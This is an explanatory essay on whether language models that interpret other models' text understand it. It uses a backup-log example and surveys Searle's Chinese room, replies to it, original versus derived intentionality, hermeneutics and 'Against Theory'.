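# Whether systems that interpret AI-generated text understand it, and how that differs from understanding while generating

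## Generating, interpreting and understanding text

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, both write and process text, and a growing share of the text they process was written by other models. A model may grade an answer, condense a report or act on a message before any person has looked at it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the model understands the text or only behaves as though it did. They also disagree about whether one model could understand a text that another wrote without understanding it.

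Suppose model A runs a company's nightly maintenance and writes in a log, "The backup failed at 02:10; do not delete the old copy." An hour later model B, whose job is to free disk space, takes the log as input and leaves the old copy alone. A week later an engineer reads the log and sees why the disk is nearly full. Almost anyone would say that the engineer understood the sentence. It is harder to say whether B did, because it acted as a reader who understood would have, but so would a script that only looks for the words "do not delete". A is harder still to judge, because people normally assume that whoever writes a sentence understands it, and it is not obvious that this holds for a machine.

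### How a model reads and writes

In the technical sense, a language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) base their account of language models in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* on this operation, and most of what a chat assistant does comes from repeating it.

Before text reaches the model, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns into 359, 71 and 66291. The fragments need not mean anything on their own. In English most tokens are whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German title that becomes 27 tokens.

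For each token, the model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers set in training, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The numbers the model computes this way at each position in a text are its hidden states. When B processes the log line, the hidden state at "copy" can reflect that the copy is old, that deleting it is banned and that a backup failed. B's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same throughout. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) stresses that models do not go on learning while in use. So if B grasps anything of this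 particular sentence, that understanding has to lie in what it computes from the sentence.

At the last position the model converts the final vector into a score *s(w)* for every token *w* in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities:

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Whoever runs the model can choose the temperature, *T*. Jurafsky and Martin use the prefix "So long and thanks for", after which their model gives probabilities of .44 to "all", .33 to "the", .15 to "your" and .08 to "that". Suppose those are the values at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.5, the formula squares the odds between any two candidates, so "all" rises to about .58 and "that" drops to about .02.

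A sampling program then picks one token, and the output depends heavily on how it picks. University of Washington course slides titled *Large Language Models* show three ways to complete "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most likely token gives "the capital of France". Drawing at random from the whole distribution gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". Drawing only from the most likely tokens, those that together make up 90 per cent of the probability, gives "known for its stunning architecture". The program adds the chosen token to the input and the model runs again, repeating the process for each new token. After "all" is added, for example, Jurafsky and Martin's model gives "the" a probability of .77.

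A model also answers questions by continuing text. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and after "Charles" to "Darwin". Developers then train the model further on hundreds of thousands of questions and instructions, which makes helpful continuations more likely. B's decision about the disk is also a continuation. B's prompt contains the log and its instructions, and its reply begins with "keep" or "delete" depending on the probabilities and the random draw.

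A model that generates text also reads it, since each token it produces becomes part of its input alongside the prompt. When model A passes its text to model B, B receives only the finished string. Lin distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the particular sample it produces. B receives the sample without the probability, perhaps .33, that A gave to some other word. How much of A's hidden states B could recover by reading the string is an empirical question.

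### Generator and interpreter as roles

A generator produces a text. An interpreter takes that text as input and judges it, summarises it, answers questions about it or acts on it. The same system can take either role. If B adds "Old copy kept, disk 94% full" to the log, B is a generator, and A is an interpreter when it takes in that line the following night. A and B may even be the same model running under two sets of instructions. In that case, asking whether B can understand text that A did not understand means asking whether a model can understand a sentence when reading it but not when writing it.

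Several kinds of interpreter may process A's sentence. An LLM judge, a large language model used to grade or compare texts, might score the log entry for clarity. A summariser might shorten the night's log to "one backup failure" and omit the most important instruction. An agent, which is a model with software around it that carries out actions, might do what B did. Lin describes how such software treats some of the model's output as a command to a tool or database, runs the command, and puts the result into the next prompt. The program that executes the command is also an interpreter. It deletes the old copy if ordered to, but nobody supposes that it understands anything. The engineer reads the sentence last, and in some deployments no engineer reads it.

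Calling something an interpreter describes its behaviour (what it outputs in response to its inputs) without reference to what goes on inside it. Understanding is a grasp of what the text says. The main dispute is whether understanding requires more than the right behaviour.

### Three senses of "understand"

People who argue about machine understanding sometimes mean different things by "understanding". In one sense, the engineer understands the log line if she knows it means that a certain process failed at a certain time and that the reader must not delete a certain file. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls this linguistic understanding, or competence with words and their meanings, and leaves it to philosophers of language.

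Those philosophers disagree about whether to explain meaning or understanding first. *Meaning and understanding* (Rumfitt, 1998) describes theorists who first explain what meaning is, in terms of truth or inference for instance, and then explain understanding as correctly recovering that meaning. It contrasts them with an influential school for which questions about meaning are fundamentally questions about understanding. If meaning comes first, A's sentence can have a meaning that A never grasped, but if understanding comes first, it is less clear what a sentence could mean when nothing that wrote or used it understood it.

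Even understanding what a sentence says may not be a single ability. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) objects to the proposal that understanding is pairing an expression with its correct meaning, because there are several ways to get an expression right. Someone may be able to continue talking coherently, identify what the words refer to, tell what the speaker wants, or carry out the action in question. It is possible to do one of these without another. In the log example, B might write a fluent continuation of the log and still delete the wrong file because it took "the old copy" to be last month's.

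An engineer who grasps all of this may still not know why the backup failed. Much recent work in epistemology uses "understanding" to mean grasping why something is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a person who understands a coffee spill by connecting it with the knee that jostled the table. A person can know an isolated fact, such as that it is raining, but understanding of this explanatory kind involves grasping how facts depend on one another. In reading, explanation and linguistic competence overlap more than the examples suggest. A's sentence has only a semicolon between the failure and the prohibition, and a reader who did not see that the failure was the reason for the prohibition would have missed part of the message.

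Understanding can also mean conscious grasp, the experience a reader has on understanding a line. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like, experiential understanding, and holds that current models have a good deal of the functional kind but lack the experiential kind. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites conspiracy theories, which can give an audience a rich sense of understanding from very poor explanations. But de Regt was writing about science, and the people he had in mind are conscious even when they lack that feeling, so his argument leaves open whether a system with no experience at all could grasp a sentence.

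The dispute about machine interpreters is mainly about whether they grasp a text's content. Explanation and consciousness are relevant when someone argues that grasping the content requires them.

### Why correct behaviour might not be enough

B left the old copy alone, but that doesn't settle whether B understood, partly because one correct response is poor evidence. The crude script also leaves the copy alone, and it would have deleted the copy if A had written "please keep the old one". A correct response is still some evidence of understanding, so a maxim reproduced in *Understanding Understanding* (2024) seems too strong: "Doing something correctly, therefore, is not, by itself, evidence of understanding." The evidence becomes better when someone has changed the wording and the circumstances and the responses have changed as they should.

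The psychologist Tomer Ullman ran a check of this sort in 2023, which Keller and Eisenmann review. In a standard test story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the reader must infer that the person believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, a long-superseded model, handled the original story but missed the difference in many of Ullman's variants. It seemed to be matching a familiar story without following the new one. But Pi and colleagues later found that many of the errors on these modified stories went away once the text spelled out what a transparent bag implies, which suggests that those errors came from misunderstanding the bag rather than the person's beliefs. Each round of testing changed what it was reasonable to think about the models, as one would expect of behavioural evidence.

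Further tests cannot resolve the deeper doubt about whether any amount of correct behaviour would add up to understanding. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) separates the epistemological question of how anyone could tell that a system understands from the metaphysical question of what its understanding would consist in. In *Semantic engines* (1981), the philosopher John Haugeland drew a related distinction between two strategies for criticising artificial intelligence. Critics using the "poor substitute" strategy argue that machines of this kind will never even act as if they understood. Those using the "hollow shell" strategy argue that a machine would not understand however well it acted, because it would lack some further ingredient X. Haugeland compares the first strategy to claiming that nobody can make coal tar taste like wine, and the second to claiming that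 a drink made from coal tar is not wine whatever it tastes like.

Haugeland thought the poor-substitute strategy was much more likely to succeed. For reading, at least, it now looks unlikely to. Keller and Eisenmann report that models scored almost perfectly on the standard tests of question answering and language understanding, and soon did the same on several harder tests that researchers had built to replace them. The case against machine understanding therefore depends more on the hollow-shell strategy than it did in 1981. The best-known example of that strategy is John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. Ned Block's imagined machine, which looks up all its replies in a vast table, serves a similar purpose.

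Some researchers reject the strategy. *Understanding Understanding* quotes Arcas, who wrote in 2022 that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". The phrase "in any falsifiable sense" matters most, because if two systems respond alike in every possible test, no test of their responses can show that only one of them understands. A hollow-shell critic can accept this and still deny that it settles the matter. An intermediate position is also possible, because researchers can examine more than responses. The script and B differ inside, and someone with the right tools could describe how. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that findings about models' inner workings make it increasingly hard to maintain that models merely imitate, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

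### Original and derived intentionality

Haugeland considers both consciousness and caring about anything as candidates for X. Another candidate is intentionality, the property of being about something, and most of the argument about machine interpreters is about this one. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, observe that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, defines intentionality as the feature of certain mental states by which they are directed at objects and states of affairs in the world. Beliefs and desires have it, unlike undirected anxiety. Sentences seem to have it too, since A's sentence is about a backup.

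Characters in a log, however, appear to be about something only because somebody takes or uses them that way. Haugeland calls this derivative intentionality and gives smoke signals and writing as examples. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has in its own right. A hollow-shell critic can then say, as Searle does, that a computer's symbols have only derivative intentionality. Searle argues that a computer that prints "4" in reply to "2 plus 2" has no idea that "4" means 4, and that any aboutness its output appears to have is in the minds of the people who program it, supply the input and interpret the output. In 1980 he could assume that the interpreter was a person. But the first interpreter of A's log line is another computer, which by Searle's reasoning has no original intentionality and so cannot give the line meaning.

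Dennett and Haugeland use a soft-drink machine that accepts US quarters to show how derived intentionality works. Inserting a quarter puts the machine into a certain internal state, and if a worthless metal disc produces the same state, that counts as a mistake. Suppose the machine is then moved to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which American mints struck from the same stock as quarters. The owners there want balboas, so a US quarter that triggers the mechanism now counts as the mistake. The mechanism is the same, but the content of its internal state (what the state represents, and so what would make it correct or incorrect) has changed because the owners' purposes are different.

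Whether anything has original intentionality is controversial. Dennett and Haugeland say the most promising approach treats mental states as representations and denies that their aboutness is original either. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that Dennett's arguments don't establish this for the contents of thoughts. If Dennett is right, the engineer may still have a far richer grasp of the log line than B, but the difference cannot be that the engineer's thoughts have original intentionality and B's states do not.

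Haugeland himself had a doubt about the hollow-shell argument. A book does nothing about the opinions in it, which is one reason to credit them to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them against attack and change them in response to counter-evidence, so it would be difficult to insist that they were really someone else's. B falls somewhere between the book and the robot. It acts on the log line, and it would probably change course if it learned that the backup had succeeded. But with fixed weights, the change would last only while the correction stayed in its input or in notes that its software fed back to it.

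### Five views

If the aboutness of A's sentence is derived, it has to come from somewhere, and the possible sources include A, B, the engineer and everyone who used the same English words before them. The main views of machine interpretation differ over the source, and over whether B needs anything beyond its abilities in order to understand:

- Running a program is never enough for understanding, so B understood as little as A did, and only the engineer understood the sentence.
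- A model has no communicative intention, no aim of getting a particular thing across to an audience, and any meaning in its text is meaning that a reader has supplied.
- Words have public meanings, which a community of speakers has established over time, and A's sentence can therefore be about a backup whatever goes on inside A.
- The content of a sign depends on its consumer, the system that uses the sign to guide what it does next, so that B's use of the log line might give it a content that A did not.
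- Understanding is a capacity that a system exercises in reading and writing alike, and a model that has it as an interpreter has it as a generator too.

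## The view that machine interpreters understand nothing

Two arguments support the view that B understood the log line no better than A did. First, Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough for understanding. The second argument comes from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. The twentieth-century philosophers Hans-Georg Gadamer and Paul Ricoeur treated understanding as an event in the life of a reader with a past and a point of view, and it is hard to see what in B's operation could count as such a life. A person can accept either argument without the other, and objections to Searle often don't apply to the hermeneutic argument.

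### The Chinese room

Searle devised the Chinese room as an argument about machines that read, though it often comes up in discussions of machines that talk. In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that took in short stories and answered questions about them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies Searle's example as SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism. In one of Searle's sample stories, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, most people answer no, although the story never states this. A program like Schank's could give the same answer because it held a script, a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

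SAM was therefore an interpreter, and the dispute was about whether it understood what it read. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank wrote in 1978 that it did, but he meant that it could build a linked causal chain representing the events of a story. By 2015 he held that no computer understands what someone tells it. Searle argued against the stronger claim that a suitably programmed computer understands a story in the same literal sense as a person does. He called this claim strong AI and did not attribute it to Schank himself. He had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

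Searle imagines himself in a locked room with three batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters mean nothing to him. He uses rules written in English to match characters across the batches by shape alone and to choose which characters to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program and take the characters he hands back as answers. In time he follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. They also give him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers in the ordinary way.

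From the outside, Searle's answers about the two stories are equally good. But he knows that the English story is about a hamburger and has no idea what the Chinese one is about. He has everything that a computer running the program has, so if that doesn't enable him to understand the Chinese story, it doesn't enable the computer to understand it either. Searle understands some French and less German, but he thinks the computer doesn't understand the story even partly.

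The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy condenses this into a short argument. If strong AI is true, there is a program that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false. In 1984 Searle added a more general argument, with three premises:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Human minds have mental contents.
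3. Form by itself does not constitute content and is not sufficient for it.

Searle concluded that no program is sufficient by itself for a mind. A program is formal because it operates on symbols by their shape, or by the voltages that stand in for shape, regardless of what the symbols mean. The room supports the third premise, since the man has all the formal rules and does not know what the story is about. SIUE's *Searle*, a university teaching outline of one of Searle's later articles, adds a logical reason. A formal system can be interpreted in infinitely many ways, so rules for rearranging marks do not determine whether the marks concern hamburgers or backups. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller have since made a related claim about models that learn only from text.

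### Why a second program would change nothing

If the premises of Searle's Chinese room argument hold, they apply to a machine that interprets text as well as to one that generates it. Suppose Searle, in his room, hands out the Chinese for "The backup failed at 02:10; do not delete the old copy." A man in a second room, who also knows no Chinese, takes the slip, follows his own English rule book and hands out the Chinese for "keep". Both men have only matched shapes, and neither has learned that there is a backup.

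Adding more rooms would not produce understanding, because A's program followed by B's is just a longer program, and whatever is true of programs in general is true of it. Adding an LLM judge to grade B's decision, or another model to check the judge, only makes the program longer. Better models would not change the conclusion, because the argument applies even if the answers are perfect.

The argument also rules out B understanding what A did not, because reading is as much a formal operation as writing. The engineer does understand the sentence when she reads it a week later, but that cannot mean B understood it earlier.

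### The systems reply

Many of Searle's critics agree that the man does not understand Chinese but argue that the whole system does. This is the "systems reply", and the system it refers to includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. In B's case, the processor that carries out the arithmetic corresponds to the man. The disagreement is about whether the running model understands the log, since nobody claims that the processor does.

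Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and the characters and do all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, yet he still does not know that any of the characters refer to hamburgers. Searle also rejects the suggestion that a subsystem that understands Chinese has formed in the man's head, alongside the one that understands English. He replies that the two would not be remotely alike, because the English one knows that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He argues that the only reason to believe in the Chinese subsystem is that it gives good answers, and whether good answers are sufficient for understanding is the point in dispute. He adds that his stomach also takes in inputs and transforms them, so the systems reply, if sound, would imply that his stomach understands something.

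According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block both argued that the memorising man would resemble two people in one head, one of whom speaks only English. The English speaker's ignorance of Chinese would be no evidence about the other. Cole also pointed to the range of the conversation. SAM could answer a few questions about what happened in a restaurant, but the man in the room has to pass for a Chinese speaker on any subject, so the people outside might ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies would not be Searle's and would not draw on his memories or opinions. If anyone there understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his own failure to understand does not show that no one does.

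According to this version of the objection, the virtual mind reply, a running program may create an agent distinct from both the machine and its operator. This fits language models rather well, since even if A and B are the same model, the maintenance agent and the disk-cleaning agent could each have their own understanding, or one could understand while the other doesn't. Roger Penrose finds the idea incredible. He imagines the population of India carrying out the computation by hand and doubts that this would create a disembodied understanding that none of them noticed.

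Searle's answer fails as a proof. He infers that if the man does not understand something, nothing the man carries out could understand it. Paul and Patricia Churchland point out that no neuron in a person's brain understands English either, although the whole brain does. But the systems reply only blocks Searle's conclusion and gives no reason to think that B did understand the log. Anyone who claims it did must still explain what B has that a stomach lacks.

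### Whether a running program is only form

Other critics deny that a conclusion about computers follows from the premise that programs are formal. In a parody reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Chalmers argues that because recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, carrying out a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. A machine running a program, unlike the program itself, is a physical system in which each state causes the next. Searle had anticipated something like this objection in 1980, arguing that a particular machine's causal properties are irrelevant to the program because the same program could run on something that lacks them, such as a set of water pipes.

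In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that computation exists only relative to an observer. On this view, a wall runs the WordStar word processor if someone finds a pattern in its molecules' movements that matches the program. Chalmers, Block and Haugeland replied that a system runs a program only if it would also have done what the program requires on other inputs, and a wall would not. B meets this condition, since a different log entry would have led it to compute other hidden states and perhaps delete the copy. So B's processing does not depend on how anyone describes it, though this does not show that its states are about backups.

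Language models also differ from SAM in ways that may lead fewer people to agree with Searle about them. The Churchlands accepted that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, and Andy Clark accepted that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants. But they thought the room used the wrong kind of computation. The Churchlands held that a brain is a network that transforms vectors rather than manipulating symbols by rule. Schank's group wrote SAM's scripts by hand, whereas B gets its weights from training and processes the log line by transforming vectors, so the concession about SAM does not automatically extend to B.

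Searle's reply to a simulated brain would apply here too. He has the man open and close valves in a set of water pipes, in the same pattern as the neurons firing in a Chinese speaker's brain, and finds it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in the original argument the man could report that he did not understand Chinese, while here the reader has to rely on an intuition that waterworks don't understand anything. The Churchlands thought such intuitions were weak evidence about complex, unfamiliar systems. They imagined somebody who waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves.

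Speed may mislead people in the same way. Steven Pinker argued that Searle had slowed the computation until it no longer looked like understanding, much as the magnet moves too slowly to give visible light. Tim Maudlin disagreed that speed matters, and the encyclopedia adds that the existence of aliens who thought a thousand times faster than humans would not show that humans fail to understand their own languages. A man working through B's calculations by hand would need far longer than the hour between A's entry and B's decision, which is a reason to distrust a quick judgment that the man and his papers do or do not understand.

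### The robot reply and an interpreter that acts

Some of Searle's critics conceded that a computer confined to a room could not understand stories. They argued that if the computer controlled a robot with a camera, arms and legs, its symbols could get their meaning from the robot's interactions with the world. Searle observed that this gives up the claim he was attacking, because it makes understanding depend on causal relations with the world as well as on a program. He then imagined the man from the Chinese room inside the robot. Some of the characters the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he knows neither of these facts and is still only matching symbols he doesn't understand.

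Jerry Fodor replied that Searle had found one causal connection that does not produce understanding, a man shuffling papers in the robot's head, and had inferred that none would. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were. Tim Crane, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, thought that a man who had memorised the rules and then spent time among Chinese people would soon realise what the symbols meant. Unlike that man, B has fixed weights and cannot learn as it goes, so it could keep such a discovery only in its prompt or its notes.

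B is already a little like the robot, since its software carries out its commands and returns the results. Searle would answer that the man in his example could receive a slip and hand back the characters for "keep" without knowing that there is a disk. Everything reaches B as tokens, so its sensors literally provide only more symbols.

B's case is better than SAM's in one respect, though. SAM never interacted with hamburgers, whereas B can issue a command that deletes the file "the old copy" refers to. If it deletes the wrong file, an error message or an unexpected figure for free space may change what it does next. So the words "the old copy" have a short, two-way causal connection to the thing they refer to. The connection is weaker for "failed at 02:10", which refers to an event that was over before B started. An LLM judge that only scores the entry for clarity hardly interacts with the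 backup at all. If the robot reply works, it probably works only for some interpreters, and perhaps only for some words within a sentence.

Searle wins the narrow argument over whether a program is sufficient by itself for understanding, because anyone who makes the robot reply has given up that claim. But a company that installs B connects it to files, tools and people. Searle's only argument against the connected system, the one about the man in the robot's head, has the same weakness as his argument about the man who memorised the rules.

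Searle accepted that a machine could understand. Brains are machines, he wrote, and an artefact made of other materials might understand too if it duplicated the brain's causal powers. He considered intentionality a biological phenomenon, like lactation or photosynthesis, and pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. The comparison with reading is imperfect, because B's decision really does leave the file on the disk. Searle could reply that keeping the file is only behaviour, but he would then have to say what the extra causal powers contribute, which he never did in detail. Zenon Pylyshyn illustrated the difficulty by supposing that surgeons replace a person's brain cells one by one with chips that do the same job. The person would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view would at some point stop meaning anything by it.

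### Understanding as an event in a reader's life

The hermeneutic argument is about how readers understand texts, not about programs. *Interpretation Without an Interpreter* (Volovyk, 2026) presents Gadamer's view that understanding is more than decoding, an event in which someone experiences a text and enters into dialogue with it. Readers come to a text from a particular place in history and with prejudices, in the old sense of judgements made beforehand. They understand the text when their own horizon, the range of what they can see from where they stand, fuses with that of the text. Ricoeur added that meaning comes from a reader's lived experience rather than the automatic processing of signs, and that reading also reveals something about the reader.

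If the engineer has lost a week's data in an earlier failure, she reads "do not delete the old copy" with that loss in mind, and she may realise that she has been trusting the nightly run too much. B receives the same characters, but it has no earlier loss to remember, and another would not harm it.

Searle's critics have no easy answer to this. The systems reply does not help, because the whole system has no more of a life than its processor. Building B out of living neurons, which Searle might accept, would not be enough either if B had no history of its own. The robot reply does somewhat better, since a robot that acted in one place for years and remembered it would begin to have a past.

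One could object that models do have a background. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Hermeneutics*, point out that the training data reflect the internet culture of the early twenty-first century, and that engineers in a particular milieu chose the data and the training goals. A model therefore approaches a text with expectations formed at a certain time and place, much as Gadamer's reader does. A follower of Gadamer could reply that these are other people's expectations, which the model has never had to live by. That seems right, but people also take most of their prejudices from others, so the difference must lie in having to live by them rather than in where they came from.

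### Interpretation with no human reader

Gadamer and Ricoeur assumed that the interpreter was a person. Volovyk asks what becomes of their account when models read each other. In her main example, a language model writes social media posts on someone's behalf, and another program, built on the same model, analyses and ranks them. An algorithm then delivers the posts to users, who have a model write their comments. No person has to read anything at any stage. She also mentions financial, legal and marketing reports that one model writes and another analyses, after which decisions follow automatically.

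Volovyk argues that a person is still present in such chains through the prompt. Whoever writes B's instructions decides in advance what B should look for in a log and what counts as a successful reading, and so sets the range of possible interpretations. The models then refine and rework one another's output, reproducing the form of a dialogue with no person taking part. In her view, the meaning that circulates is real enough to lead to decisions but extremely fragile, because it lasts only as long as the algorithms and infrastructure that sustain it.

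Volovyk leaves open whether the models understand. She says their understanding may have "operational validity" even if no human experiences it, and that philosophers can either widen the concept of interpretation or reserve real understanding for human experience. Several writers she draws on would widen the concept, including N. Katherine Hayles, who argues that much cognition, in both people and machines, happens without consciousness. Volovyk's examples are sketches without measurements from an actual system, and she gives no criterion for distinguishing a chain of models that understands text from one that only passes it along. The article describes a problem that such chains create for hermeneutics, but does not argue against machine understanding.

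Kommers and colleagues, a large group of humanities scholars and computer scientists, hold that generative models already "do" interpretation, though differently from people and without human intentions. They call the models context machines because a model's basic task is to find what comes next given the context so far. They argue that any system with that task has to deal with three features of interpretation. First, meaning depends on context, so a reader today relates differently to *Huckleberry Finn* than a nineteenth-century American reader did. Second, a text can have several legitimate readings, because communities make sense of things in different ways. Third, some ambiguity is worth keeping, since a poem loses much of its richness if every uncertainty in it is removed.

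These difficulties matter less for a maintenance log than for a novel. B has to work out from the context which copy is the old one, but if the phrase still has two possible readings, B should resolve the ambiguity or ask. Kommers and colleagues accept that many applications need this kind of disambiguation, and object only to treating it as all there is to interpretation.

They also see in attention the hermeneutic circle, in which a reader uses the parts of a text to understand the whole and the whole to understand the parts. The comparison only partly fits a model like B. Because attention draws only on earlier tokens, the model cannot return to the word "backup" and revise the hidden state there in light of what follows. It can register a changed reading at a later position, and a model that writes notes and then processes them comes closer to a circle.

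Kommers and colleagues want better tests of models, ones that run over several exchanges, involve people and take cultural context into account. They report no experiments, so studies in which models interpret literary and religious texts are a better guide to how well models interpret texts. But their article shows that a person can take hermeneutics seriously and still count what a model does as interpretation. They do not argue that this interpretation amounts to understanding, and a strict follower of Gadamer could accept nearly everything they say about models while denying that any model has understood a text.

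### Whether understanding requires consciousness

Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding and intentionality, and its main conclusion did not mention consciousness. Thirty years later he said the Chinese room had shown that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that the original argument does not directly support this change. Searle links intentionality to consciousness with the further thesis that a state with original intentionality must be at least potentially conscious. Someone who rejects that thesis can hold that a program might produce understanding without consciousness, or that a robot might be as conscious as a dog but understand no language.

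Whether the hermeneutic argument requires a reader to be conscious depends on what "lived experience" means. If it means felt experience, the reader has to be conscious. If it means having a history, a standpoint and something at stake, a system might conceivably have all of these and feel nothing. Volovyk writes of meaning that a subject "lives through", which could refer to either kind of experience.

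The Chinese room itself gives the best reason to think that understanding requires consciousness. The man can tell that he does not understand the Chinese stories because reading them feels nothing like reading the English ones. His answers alone would not reveal the difference. Terry Horgan concluded in 2013 that genuine original intentionality requires inner states with a felt character. Stevan Harnad argues that even a robot whose symbols were connected to the world through its senses would lack the feeling of understanding. Their view would also explain why adding more models to a chain does not produce understanding, since the text would never reach anyone to whom it meant anything.

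Dennett accused Searle of confusing the claim that meaning cannot come from syntax with the claim that consciousness of meaning cannot. A system might grasp what a sentence means without being aware that it does. Larry Hauser raised a similar doubt about the man in Searle's Chinese room, who finds it obvious that he understands nothing but might be mistaken. People already credit toddlers and dogs with some understanding of words without first finding out what either experiences.

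The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer 12. But you consciously experienced hearing and understanding the question "what is the sum of 10 and 14". If that experience determined what you understood, you misunderstood a question you answered correctly. It seems more natural to say that you understood the question and that something went wrong with the experience. That counts against the idea that experience determines what a person understands. It does not show that a system with no experience could understand anything, because you still have conscious experiences in this case.

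Philosophers also discuss zombies, imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but experience nothing. If understanding requires consciousness, a zombie that read the log and saved the backup would not have understood the log. But other people could not distinguish the zombie from a conscious reader, and natural selection would not favor either one, so the encyclopedia suggests that the distinction makes no difference. That argument is inadequate, because the same reasoning would make it unimportant whether a creature is in pain. Still, understanding differs from pain in one relevant way, because people teach language, and check that a learner has understood it, by what the learner says and does.

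The case that linguistic understanding requires consciousness therefore seems the weaker one. It relies on a man comparing two of his own experiences, and noticing a difference between them does not show that understanding consists in that difference. If consciousness is necessary, nothing B does with the log line can show whether B understood it. There would also be little reason to expect A and B to differ in whether they understood it, particularly if they are the same model, unless the model were conscious when it read but not when it wrote.

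## The view that the reader supplies the meaning

The engineer who reads A's log line learns that a backup failed. Some philosophers and literary theorists would deny that she learned this from the sentence's meaning, because they think it had none. They hold that text means something only if somebody meant something by it, and that a language model never means anything by what it writes. On their view, the engineer supplied whatever meaning she found in the line. Searle doubted that a machine could understand a text, but this argument gives a reason to doubt that a machine's text has any meaning for a person or a machine to understand.

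### The wave poem

In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", the literary theorists Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels imagine somebody walking on a beach who finds the first stanza of Wordsworth's "A Slumber Did My Spirit Seal" in the sand. Another wave washes up and leaves the second stanza. As Siraganian (2021) explains in *Against Theory, now with bots!*, the walker can suppose that an agent capable of intentions wrote the lines, perhaps the living sea or Wordsworth's ghost. Or she can attribute the marks to erosion and percolation, in which case they only look like words. Knapp and Michaels saw no third possibility, in which the marks are words with a meaning nobody intended. They held that a text's meaning is the same thing as what its author meant.

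They also asked whether computers can speak. They thought language requires intention, so the only real question for them was whether computers can have intentions, which they left to empirical inquiry. In 2021, Siraganian thought the answer was still no, citing Dennett's 2019 remark that the machines of the day lacked goals and strategies that would let them reflect on their own thinking. This is weak evidence about A, which belongs to a later generation of systems.

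In June 2023, Critical Inquiry, the journal that had published the essay, revisited it in a forum on meaning and intent "in the time of stochastic parrots" (*Again Theory*, 2023). "Stochastic parrots" is a nickname for language models from a paper by the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues. According to Katz (2023), in *Presence in Language Learning Models*, Knapp and Michaels's position implies that models' texts are not really texts, and that people who take them to mean something are under a delusion, though perhaps a pleasant and harmless one. Katz found this a narrow place to start. He preferred Ted Underwood's contribution, which suggests that a graduate student who fell asleep in 1982 and woke in 2022 might see language models as a triumph for the theorists Knapp and Michaels had attacked. Those theorists held that language is a system that shapes what people can think, and not just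 a medium for expressing individuals' thoughts.

Unlike Knapp and Michaels, the legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover argue, in a 2018 book, that meaning resides in the receiver of a message. On their view, the answers of a voice assistant such as Siri could deserve free-speech protection even though Siri intends nothing. Siraganian replies that the same reasoning would protect a program that produced random words from dead languages, as long as the average person found the experience valuable. Michaels (2025) objects more generally, in *Action/intention/interpretation/ambition*, that if a text means whatever a reader takes it to mean, no reader can get it wrong, and two readers who respond differently are only reporting their reactions rather than disagreeing.

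Michaels's objection also counts against his own view when the text comes from a machine. Suppose two engineers argue about whether "the old copy" in A's line is last week's or last month's. They think they disagree about what the line means. But if A had no intention, Knapp and Michaels's view implies that the engineers have nothing to disagree about.

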